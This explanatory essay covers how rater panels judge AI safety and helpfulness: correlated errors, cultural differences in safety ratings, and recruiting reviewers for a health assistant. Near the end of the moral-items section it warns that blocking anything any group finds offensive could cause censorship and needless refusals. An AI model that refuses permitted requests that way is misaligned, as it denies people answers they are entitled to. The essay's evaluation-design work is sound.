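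A panel drawn from one culture might approve an answer unanimously with probability 0.8, whether the answer is universally useful or merely suits that culture. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so unanimous approval does not change the odds that the answer is universally useful. More raters from that culture will not help unless they change the ratio. The vote may still help rule out answers that are bad for everyone, since the panel would probably reject most of those.

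Suppose a mixed panel would be unanimous with probability 0.7 if an answer is universally useful and 0.1 if it is only locally liked. Unanimity is then seven times as likely in the first case, so if both cases were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous vote would raise the chance that the answer is universally useful from 50 to 87.5 percent. A split vote, which has probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, would lower that chance from 50 to 25 percent. These figures are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to estimate real ones from answers whose effects on each group are already known.

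The calculation also leaves out answers that, like flattery, can please every group without helping anyone. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 40 percent chance of universal usefulness, 40 percent of local liking and 20 percent of a mistake that all groups share. If the mixed panel would also be unanimous about the shared mistake with probability 0.7, a unanimous vote raises the chance of universal usefulness only to about 61 percent. The vote nearly rules out local liking, but universal usefulness remains twice as likely as a shared mistake.

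McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, apply the same reasoning to majority votes. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people might say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. If 80 percent of people would say yes were it true, but only 60 percent do, the vote is weaker support than it looks and may even count against the majority. McCoy and Prelec therefore ask people to predict how others will vote. The simplest version of their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. This could help a panel in which a few members know about a common misconception, but it would do little if no member had ever encountered another culture's convention.

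In extreme cases, more agreement can weaken the evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) modelled witnesses who pick out a guilty suspect from a police line-up 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. In a small share of line-ups, a flaw such as a conspicuous suspect makes each witness pick the suspect with probability 0.9, regardless of guilt. If 1 percent of line-ups are flawed in this way, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. If one in 10,000 is flawed, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues see the same idea in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom every judge had condemned.

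The paradox arises because such unreliable witnesses should rarely be unanimous. Ten of them would all pick out a guilty suspect in a fair line-up only about once in 700 cases, so as more of them agree, a biased line-up soon becomes the better explanation. Ten raters who each approve a good answer 95 percent of the time would be unanimous in 60 percent of cases, so their agreement is no cause for suspicion. Unanimity deserves more scrutiny when people normally disagree, as they do about humour or the right way to comfort someone.

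### Common causes of agreement

Culture is only one of the things that can make raters agree for reasons unrelated to quality, and each calls for a different check:

| Common cause | How it could produce agreement | A way to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Raters consider the same tone polite | Add raters from other groups of users |
| Training | Doctors all look for the same warning | Add another profession, or patients |
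| Rubric wording | A rule rewards any mention of a crisis line | Give half of the raters a different wording |
| Recruitment platform | Experienced crowd workers learn what requesters accept | Recruit some raters elsewhere |
| Surface features | Long, confident answers seem better informed | Vary length or confidence and keep the content the same |

Surface features are particularly troublesome because they can influence people from many cultures at once. Chen and colleagues studied participants born in 75 countries and found that, on average, they favoured longer answers and perceived them as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and proper names, a rough measure of specific information, had almost no association with perceived factuality. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were.

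These are associations, and longer answers may really contain more information. The effect of length was smaller, at 1.84 points, when participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation. Still, the bias could cause harm. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators were more satisfied with detailed answers that had many references, even when those answers had doubtful credibility, and the density of information hid contradictions and factual errors. As with the wrong dose of a children's medicine, having somebody check the references helps more than adding nationalities to the panel.

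### Does diversity only add noise?

A mixed panel can agree less because some of its members are worse at the job, in which case agreement falls without the verdict becoming more informative. Suppose three raters are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, so that their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Adding two independent raters who are each right only 55 percent of the time lowers the majority's accuracy to 84.7 percent. In this example, the two new raters raise the majority's accuracy only if each is right more than two thirds of the time.

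But the objection is much weaker when the original raters share their errors. For the ten raters with a correlation of 0.4, if each rater's error has a variance of 1, the variance of their average error is 0.46. Adding an eleventh rater from the same group reduces it only to 0.455. Adding a rater from another group, whose errors have a correlation of just 0.1 with the others', reduces it to 0.405. Even if this rater's errors are typically twice as large as everyone else's, the variance falls to 0.446, which is still lower than with another member of the original group.

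Raters can also be diverse without being less skilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes how people reach their judgements from how often they are right. A nurse in Lagos and a nurse in Oslo may be equally good at spotting bad advice but notice different problems. James reports that mixed groups tend to be noisier than groups of experts but are valuable for contested matters such as offensiveness, whereas legal texts often require specialists.

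Raters from other groups mostly add noise when an item has one correct answer for everyone and they are less able to recognise it. They also add noise when they can't read the language well, misunderstand the instructions, or come from a group the system will never serve. But when a group is among the intended users and its members consistently reject an answer that others like, their ratings may accurately reflect that the answer fails them. Evaluators should therefore look at each group's ratings as well as the average.

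## How judgements of safety and helpfulness differ between groups

Most evaluations collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to separate disagreement between groups from ordinary disagreement between individuals. Several research teams have therefore gathered dozens of ratings per item from people who reported their age, ethnicity or country. They found that groups judge safety and helpfulness differently, but the differences between groups are usually much smaller than the differences between individuals within a group.

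### Chatbot conversations and offensive comments

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked people to rate the safety of conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters in the US and India gave each of 990 conversations about 70 ratings. Another 123 Americans rated a separate set of 350 conversations, and Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 are the large safety panel that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed. Latino raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters ranked highest on the share who chose the most popular answer.

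*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) extended the question to 21 countries in eight regions, where 4,309 people rated how offensive they found English social media comments on a scale from 0 to 4. *D3CODE* (2024) documents the data set, which is often called D3. Average scores ranged from 0.80, in both Oceania and the region that includes China, to 1.19 in the Arab countries, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly.

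Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language, to test whether raters simply understood the word "offensive" differently. The differences between regions shrank somewhat but did not disappear. Moral values explained part of the remaining differences. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm, or about purity, gave higher offensiveness scores. All the participants read English well, so they may have had more in common with one another than the general populations of their regions do.

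Groups may differ in their average scores only because of severity, a rater's general tendency to rate harshly or mildly whatever the item, and not because they object to different things. If raters in Egypt gave every comment half a point more than raters in Canada, both groups would rank the comments in the same order. The developer of a content filter could then use the same ranking for both countries, with a different cut-off for each.

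### A varied panel and trained policy raters

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied AI-generated images rather than text. For their data set, DIVE, they recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater judged about 50 of the 1,000 images, and people from at least 20 of the groups rated each image. Raters saw the prompt with the image, and scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Agreement was low, with an overall reliability of 0.24.

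Five professionals trained in a safety policy had already judged each image, rating 24 percent unsafe by majority vote. Rastogi and colleagues compared these verdicts with the varied panel's most common score for each image. The policy raters missed many images that the panel considered biased, but fewer that it considered violent or sexually explicit. Prompts in the bias category included "a group of typical scientists" and "Mexican men". Such prompts break no rule, and a rater has to recognise a stereotype in the image to see any harm.

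The comparison makes the policy raters look more lenient than they are. Rastogi and colleagues wanted contested images, so they favoured those that earlier raters had disagreed about, and then those that the policy raters had called safe but the person who submitted them had considered unsafe. All five policy raters had called 366 of the 1,000 images safe. The published counts imply that a majority of the policy raters called about 53 percent of the original collection unsafe, more than twice the share in the sample. The selection probably also lowered the panel's reliability. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether training or background caused the gap.

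Comparisons within the varied panel avoid this problem because all its members judged images from the same set. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small evaluations by drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everybody else. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (roughly 6 percent) that the rest of the panel would have passed. Women flagged 9 to 14 images in each category that men would have passed.

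DIVE's groups are broader than their names suggest. "East Asian" included people who had registered as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" included Southeast Asians. All the raters lived in the US or the UK. DIVE therefore shows that an evaluation can miss some people's objections even within one country, but it provides little evidence about how people outside the US and UK judge images.

### Items that only one cultural group finds unsafe

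Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety data sets that report both where raters come from and their demographics. Only eight qualified, including DICES, D3 and DIVE. They then tested whether a rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, helps to predict ratings after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight data sets. The exceptions were DIVE, whose raters all lived in two countries, and a data set in which 97 percent of the raters belonged to one zone.

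To see how many individual verdicts would change, Saakyan and colleagues then used a coarser grouping, the four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map places countries on two scales drawn from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in public decisions.

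The procedure first counts, for each item, how many of a quadrant's *n* raters called it unsafe. Call this number *k*. It ignores quadrants with fewer than three raters and, where the data allow, those whose raters all have the same gender, age group or ethnicity. It then estimates the probability H that more than half of the people in that quadrant would call the item unsafe. Starting from the assumption that every unsafe rate θ is equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

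H = P(θ > 0.5), where θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The score for quadrant *q* multiplies its own probability by the probability that each of the other quadrants would call the item safe:

S_q = H_q · Π (1 − H_q′), taken over the other quadrants q′

An item counts as culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant has a score above 0.5. One example from D3 is a comment expressing disgust at how long the Catholic Church was taking to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. H is about 0.002 for the first group and 0.98 for the second, and with only these two groups the score is 0.98. A panel drawn only from the first group would have been unanimous, and no one could have told from its ratings that other people might object.

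Six data sets had enough ratings for this analysis. The table gives the share of culturally sensitive items in the four largest, including CREHate, a collection of English posts that people in five countries rated for hate speech. The last row gives the average for all six.

| Data set | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.7 | Score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DICES | 13.1% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
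| D3 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| CREHate | 11.1% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Average of all six | 10.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Some of these items were probably marked as culturally sensitive by chance. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each, and every rater has the same 20 percent chance of calling an item unsafe. Even with no difference between the groups, the procedure would mark about 11 percent of such items as culturally sensitive at the 0.5 threshold. With ten raters in each quadrant, the share would fall to about 1 percent. Adding raters helps much less if each has a 50 percent chance of calling the item unsafe, because two groups of ten would still produce a false alarm about 28 percent of the time. Shuffling the real raters at random among the quadrants and rerunning the procedure would show how much of the 10 percent is due to chance.

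Some of the rest comes from how harshly each group rates. In D3, the procedure treats any score above 0 as unsafe, even if the rater found the comment only slightly offensive. A harsher group will therefore be the only one to object to many borderline comments, even if everyone ranks the comments in the same order. The quadrant with traditional and survival values was the only one to object to 289 of D3's 485 sensitive items. For a developer with a fixed cut-off, however, the result is the same whether the group is harsher in general or objects to something in particular.

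The 10 percent could also understate the problem, because it is a share of all items, including those that nobody minds. Saakyan and colleagues' labels for DICES imply that most Indian raters would call 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and most American raters 127. Even if the 223 included all 127, an American panel would pass at least 96 of them (43 percent). People had deliberately provoked the chatbot in these conversations, so the figure would probably be different for ordinary use. The procedure also leaves out items that two quadrants find unsafe and two find safe.

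### Which models people prefer

The largest study of helpfulness that breaks results down by group is HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, participants said which model had done better overall and on four narrower questions, or declared a tie.

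Petrova and colleagues ranked the models within each group and measured how far each model's rank moved from its overall position. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of the same age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A company that tested only on young Americans could have chosen the model for a service used mostly by older Britons.

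The age effect is probably real. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in a few people's preferences could move one of them several places. But chance should affect the ethnic and political rankings too, and these moved only about half as much. The cause of the age effect is less clear, because participants chose their own topics. Older people may have asked about things that Magistral handled badly, and younger people with the same questions might have marked it down as well.

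On trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of comparisons ended in a tie, against 10 percent for the overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, but most participants were looking up information on subjects such as health, sport or cooking, and a conversation about football gives a model few chances to do anything dangerous. Agreement that two models are equally trustworthy is weak evidence if the conversations didn't test either one. Petrova and colleagues accept that measuring safety requires conversations designed to test it.

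Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and therefore benefits if developers want demographically varied panels. They published their data, so others can check the results.

### When the answers on offer are too alike

The design of a preference study can also hide differences between groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tried to capture these differences by recruiting 1,500 people from many countries, with samples that matched the census in the UK and the US, and encouraging conversations about values and controversial subjects. But participants wrote their own prompts, so a Kenyan and a Canadian who gave different ratings might have had different tastes or asked about different things.

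*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports on the Community Alignment project, which addressed the problem of candidate answers that are too alike. The researchers give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one about giving healing time. If both candidate replies are secular, the ratings will not show this difference.

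To find out what people would choose from a wider range, the researchers wrote prompts for 60 everyday tasks and prepared contrasting answers. For most prompts, two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a scale from the Inglehart-Welzel map, a third was balanced, and a fourth came from a standard model, Llama 3.3. The 15,000 participants, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each chose their favourite answers to 20 prompts. The typical participant was close to the balanced position, but every country had substantial numbers in all four quadrants of the map.

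The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and in English almost all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the region the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. When the researchers drew four English answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 percent, so the models could evidently write traditional answers.

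Raters cannot make even a consistent preference known by choosing between answers that are too alike, as one training experiment shows. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge always choose the answer closer to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. They then trained models on these choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models beat the untrained ones on the chosen values only about as often as chance. When it chose among deliberately varied answers, the trained models won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time.

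The survey may overstate how much people differ. Its main analysis leaves out every choice of the Llama answer, so it drops some of the people who were happy with the usual style. If both scales had equal numbers of prompts, each person's score on a scale also rests on only about seven choices, so scores would spread out a good deal even if everyone chose at random. But the point about narrow choices doesn't depend on the exact spread.

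The project has since released 233,319 comparisons of deliberately varied answers, made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices on the same item, which PRISM did not allow.

### The case that group differences are small

The same studies can also support the conclusion that where raters live explains little of their disagreement. In D3, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, while country accounted for 2.9 percent and region for 0.7 percent. Two people from the same country were therefore likely to disagree almost as much as two people from different continents. With more than 150,000 ratings, even slight differences between regions are statistically significant.

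The differences in DIVE were also slight. The largest was between Black and White raters. When one rating from each group was compared, the probability that the Black rater had given the higher harm score was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps between ethnic groups and between men and women narrowed when raters estimated how harmful an image would seem to other people. Raters seem to have had some idea of how others would react, even when they did not share the reaction.

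Saakyan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Across the eight data sets, cultural zone explained on average about 5 percent of the variation between raters, and demographics explained about the same. The average for cultural zone falls to about 3 percent without *CULTURALFRAMES*, where it explained 18 percent. Raters in that data set judged images of their own countries, so some of the variation may come from differences between the images. About 90 percent of items were not culturally sensitive even at the loosest threshold, although the data sets consist largely of provocative or offensive material.

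Groups also agree on some favourites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, came first overall in HUMAINE, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models, and led on all five questions. It was first among older people in both countries. A panel from almost any of these groups would probably have ranked it near the top, which would be enough for a developer who only needs to pick one good model for everyone.

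This is a strong case against treating nationality or ethnicity as a guide to what a particular person thinks, but a weaker defence of panels from one group. Saakyan and colleagues' 5 percent measures how much cultural zone helps to explain whether a rater is generally harsh or mild. Their model adds the same amount to every rating from a zone, so it cannot detect that a group is harsher about religion and milder about swearing. Two groups could have identical averages and still object to entirely different items.

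The other reason is that a group difference, like any shared error, does not average out as a panel grows. Take the D3 figures, and suppose every rater comes from one country. With *n* raters, individual differences contribute 39.5/*n* to the variance of the panel's average, on a scale where the total variance of single ratings is 100. Country and region together contribute 3.6, however many raters there are:

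| Raters from one country | Contribution of individual differences | Contribution of country and region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

With five raters, the choice of individuals matters more than the choice of country. With 50, the choice of country matters more than four times as much as the choice of individuals. An evaluator with a panel of three can therefore reasonably ignore a small difference between groups, since the panel's verdicts are unreliable anyway. But a small difference does not justify using a large panel from one country to represent others.

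### What a panel from one culture can judge

None of these studies focused on factual questions, and their results give little reason to doubt that a competent panel from one country can check arithmetic or a drug interaction. The exception is facts that vary by place, such as crisis hotline numbers. Adding more groups of raters may not improve factual checking. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was popular with old and young, ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of automated tests of what models know and can do.

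A panel can judge style with confidence only for people like its members. Magistral ranked second in HUMAINE for how smoothly it conversed but seventh for reasoning, so younger users may have liked it largely for its manner. To study style separately from content, *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) gave people from different countries five replies that expressed the same idea in different styles, and asked which would be most appropriate in the culture they grew up in. This is a better question for a panel from one culture than which reply is best, because its members can answer it.

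Moral items are the riskiest for such a panel because its members may all consider something harmless that deeply offends other users, as happened with the comment about the Catholic Church. Asking people from several cultures which answer they prefer does not always solve the problem. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people choosing between morals drawn from stories favoured human-written morals from their own culture over those from other cultures. But they preferred AI-written morals to human-written ones in every condition, although the AI versions were more alike across languages. Raters from every culture could therefore agree on the AI version while each group lost something it valued.

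A developer who blocked everything that any group finds offensive would protect some users from insult but stop others from criticising a church. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that calls an item unsafe could lead to censorship and needless refusals. They suggest adapting a model to the place where people use it. This works less well when users in the same city disagree.

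## Choosing reviewers to match users and consequences

An evaluator can't recruit from every group that might judge answers differently, so they need a rule for choosing reviewers. A sensible one is to start with the people an answer could hurt, then find reviewers who would notice the harm. Who could be hurt depends on where and how people use the system.

*Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, journalism and education. Interviewees in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious work, often to make up for a shortage of lawyers, teachers or journalists, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were usually more cautious. In Singapore, chatbots give legal information to people in small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part. The absence of lawyers makes mistakes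 dangerous there, even though Singapore is a rich country. A wrong answer about a filing could make someone lose their claim, whereas a lawyer who got the same answer would probably catch the mistake.

The interviews can't show how common each use is, and they did not cover health. But they suggest that raters who see only the text of an answer could badly misjudge its possible consequences. Popken and Raman also spoke to companies that build or deploy language models, and none reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

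### A procedure, and a health assistant in three countries

An evaluator can choose reviewers in six steps:

1. List the users and what they will use the system for.
2. List the people it affects who never use it. Newspaper readers in India, for instance, may rely on a weather report that a journalist wrote with a chatbot.
3. List the ways an answer could harm each of these groups.
4. Decide what a person would need to know, or to have experienced, to notice each harm.
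5. Recruit people with that knowledge or experience, and set a minimum number for each harm.
6. Record who is missing.

Suppose a company wants to offer a health-information assistant in Kenya, India and the UK. Its list might begin like this:

| Possible harm | Reviewers who could notice it | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant recommends rest for a fever that could be malaria | Clinicians who treat fevers locally | 2 in each country |
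| A user takes two brands of paracetamol and damages their liver | Local pharmacists | 2 in each country |
| A person on insulin keeps to the usual dose while fasting for Ramadan | People with diabetes who have fasted, and diabetes nurses | 7 patients and 2 nurses |
| The assistant sends someone to a clinic they can't reach or afford | Rural users in Kenya and India | 7 in each country |
| A parent misreads the dose for a child | Parents who read the assistant's language with difficulty | 7 in each country |
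| Healthy but worried people fill an emergency department | Emergency nurses | 2 in each country |

Rest and fluids are reasonable advice for most fevers in Manchester. A patient with a fever in western Kenya, or one who returned to Manchester from there two weeks ago, needs a malaria test. A British panel might unanimously approve the advice to rest and drink fluids, and be right about nearly all British users. The paracetamol problem is similar, because people know the drug by local brands, such as Panadol in Kenya and Crocin in India. A panel made up only of users could easily overlook the child and the patients waiting in the emergency department, who never use the assistant.

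The minimum numbers come from a simple calculation. If each suitable reviewer notices a harm with probability *q*, and they notice it independently, the chance that all *m* of them miss it is

(1 − q)ᵐ

If a pharmacist spots a dangerous dose 80 percent of the time, two pharmacists both miss it 4 percent of the time. If a patient spots a problem 30 percent of the time, seven patients all miss it about 8 percent of the time. The 80 and 30 percent figures are guesses, but the company can estimate the real rates by mixing answers with known faults into the material that reviewers see. It should treat the combined miss rates as minimums, since pharmacists with the same training may miss the same things.

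This calculation assumes that a single objection triggers a closer look. Under a majority vote, the other reviewers would outvote the two pharmacists. But if all 62 reviewers in the table saw every answer, and each wrongly objected to 3 percent of sound answers, 85 percent of sound answers would draw at least one objection. If each answer went only to the reviewers whose concerns it raises, say eight of them, that share would fall to about 22 percent and the evaluation would cost far less. An AI model could do some of this sorting.

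The last step, writing down who is missing, is easy to skip. The panel in the table includes no one who is completely unable to read, and it would probably lack speakers of most Indian languages. Recording these gaps helps readers see whom the results may not apply to and helps the company decide whom to recruit next.

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited reviewers for specific knowledge in *Toward Cultural Alignment*. They asked 19 people from five African communities to judge whether AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes seemed authentic. Each reviewer identified with the community, had lived in its region, and spoke its language natively or regularly. The reviewers each rated 40 stories alone before discussing them in groups, so they could explain their disagreements without influencing the original ratings. They cared more about whether local foods and names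 suited the situation than about whether a story included recognisable ones.

These reviewers were well placed to notice an implausible meal or an odd form of address, but less suited to judging whether the stories would help someone manage diabetes. They were not required to have the disease, and all were between 18 and 44, while type 2 diabetes mostly affects older people. This choice of reviewers was reasonable for a study of culture, but a company testing a health assistant would need patients as well.

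### Representative and covering panels

A representative panel matches the users, so a group that makes up 5 percent of users is about 5 percent of the panel. A covering panel has enough people from every group that could be harmed, however small. The two panels can be very different, but evaluators who ask for a "diverse" panel often don't say which one they want.

Random selection produces a roughly representative panel if the panel is large, but small groups easily drop out of small panels. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, a random panel of *n* people includes at least one member with probability

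1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a group makes up 5 percent of users, a random panel of ten has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of including nobody from it. A 90 percent chance of including at least one member requires 45 raters. One member is rarely enough, and a 90 percent chance of including at least three requires 105. Most systems also serve more than one small group. With ten separate groups of 5 percent each, a random panel of 45 includes someone from all ten only about a third of the time.

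Stratified recruitment avoids this waste. The evaluator divides the population into groups, called strata, decides how many raters each group needs, and keeps recruiting until every group is full. Thirty people are then enough to have three from each of the ten groups. The DIVE study recruited its raters this way.

The price is that the panel's plain average no longer describes the users. Suppose an assistant has four groups of users, and the evaluator recruits ten people from each:

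| Group | Share of users | Share of panel | Members who object to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 25% | 10% |
| B | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 25% | 80% |

On the panel, 30 percent object. To estimate the share among users, the evaluator weights each group's result by its share of users: 0.70 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 14.5 percent. Reweighting corrects the average but makes it less precise, because ten people represent 70 percent of users. If individual ratings vary equally in every group, the weighted average from these 40 people is about as precise as one from 19 people recruited in proportion. The benefit is the 80 percent figure for group D, since a proportional panel of 40 would have included only about two people from that group.

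Reweighting can't make up for a group that has no members on the panel. It also doesn't help if the members who took part are unlike the rest of their group, as when the only rural Kenyans on a panel are university students home for the holidays.

A covering panel covers only the harms that somebody thought to list, whereas a random sample of users may include a person with a problem that nobody foresaw. The random sample is also better for deciding which of two good answers most users would prefer. A company with enough money should therefore use a covering panel to look for harm and a separate random sample to estimate general satisfaction. If money is short, it should fund the covering panel first when mistakes could injure people, and the random sample first when the worst outcome is a dull answer.

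### More items or more raters?

With a fixed budget, every extra rating per item means fewer items. The best balance depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose the aim is to estimate a system's average score, and the same *K* raters judge all *N* items. If we treat the items and raters as random samples, the variance of the average is

σ²_item / N + σ²_rater / K + σ²_noise / (N · K)

The first term reflects differences between items, the second differences in raters' severity, and the third everything else. With a total of 1,000 ratings, the third term is the same however the evaluator divides them between raters and items. If severity doesn't vary, it is best to collect one rating for each of 1,000 items. If the variance in severity is 0.3 times the variance between items, the best choice is roughly 17 raters and 58 items.

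A rater's severity matters less when the same people rate two systems, because a harsh rater marks both down. This helps explain a result in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which examined how reliably repeated studies rank systems in the same order. For a fixed total number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice. The data had only three ratings per item, however, so the study could not test the effect of using 10 or 50 ratings per item.

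Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*, using simulations based on real ratings, including the DICES and D3 data. In each simulation, one model's answers followed the same distribution as people's ratings, and a second model's answers mixed that distribution with noise. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, and checked whether a statistical test could detect that the first model was better. For every data set, at most 1,000 ratings were enough on at least one measure of quality, and the successful design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

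The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with the earlier result. If 60 percent of people call an answer safe and 40 percent call it unsafe, a model that predicts a 60–40 split and one that predicts 95–5 both get the majority verdict right, so accuracy can't separate them. Total variation, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares, is 0 for the first model and 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 for the second. But three raters are too few to measure a 60–40 split. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items generally help when only the majority vote matters, and more raters help when the range of opinion matters. For some purposes, the best number of raters may be far above ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible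 results than fewer ratings of more items.

These simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person, but in practice the same raters judge many items and carry their habits from one to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations while tracking individual raters. For comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In DICES, the best number of raters for a measure similar to total variation rose from 40 to 100.

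Neither paper tested how to divide a budget among several groups of raters, and the 2026 follow-up leaves this to future work. A cautious evaluator would assume that measuring the range of opinion within each group takes more than ten raters per group. With four groups and 100 items, that means over 4,000 ratings. For the health assistant, using that many raters makes sense for a modest set of answers on fasting or bad news. Answers about doses instead need two pharmacists checking as many as the company can afford, because any one of them could be dangerous.

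### Which characteristics to recruit for

The health panel is recruited mainly by experience, such as using insulin or living far from a clinic. Most evaluations that choose their raters deliberately select by demographics instead, partly because recruitment platforms already hold this information. There is good evidence that demographics only weakly predict how a particular person will rate something.

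In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people in the US to predict how individuals would rate texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, adding their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but adding a code for each individual improved them much more. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Where demographics did help, the gains came mostly from people with a unique combination of characteristics, which in effect identified them as individuals.

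This is a strong argument against guessing one person's opinion from their demographics, and against replacing real raters with an AI model told to play "a Hispanic woman aged 40". It is a weaker argument against using demographics to build a panel. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would object to an answer. The best guess for any member of either group is "no objection", so knowing the person's group doesn't improve the guess. But a panel of 50 people from the first group would include about 10 objectors, and a panel of 50 from the second would include about 20.

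Orlikowski and colleagues had no raters outside the US, so they couldn't test whether country matters. They cite earlier work that found the strongest effects when a text concerned the rater's own identity, as when LGBTQ raters judged homophobic comments. A general mix of tweets and emails may contain few such texts.

Saakyan and colleagues defend demographics as a practical proxy. They accept that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict safety judgements better, but note that both are difficult to measure on a large scale. A company can ask for someone's age in seconds, while a values questionnaire takes longer, and some people will reasonably object to answering it. The defence is weaker when a simple question can identify the right reviewers. To find people who have fasted while taking insulin, it is better to ask them directly than to recruit Muslims over 50. Demographics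 are most useful for finding harms that nobody has listed, because people of different ages and backgrounds are likely to have had different experiences.

To judge someone's culture, Saakyan and colleagues prefer the country where the person was born or has lived longest to the country where they live now, since recent immigrants may not have adopted local values. They trust nationality less, because people with several nationalities may report the one that earns the highest pay on crowd-work platforms. This ranking suits questions about values, but for practical knowledge the current country is often the better guide. A woman who left Kenya at the age of ten may share many Kenyan values but is unlikely to know what a clinic visit there costs today. Whoever runs the evaluation should ask reviewers for both countries and choose between them according to the harm being evaluated.

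Even accurate country data can make a panel look more varied than it is. Workers from Kenya, India and Britain on the same English-language platform all read English, have internet access and know what the platform's clients tend to accept. Platforms may make them more alike by selecting workers whom earlier clients liked. If such workers agree across three countries, their agreement may come from their shared experience of crowd work. A company can check this cheaply by recruiting some reviewers through clinics or community groups, as Ochieng and colleagues did through local networks, and comparing their ratings with those from the platform. Recruiting through local networks has its own drawback, because referrals tend to produce a panel of people who know each other.

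### Experts and users

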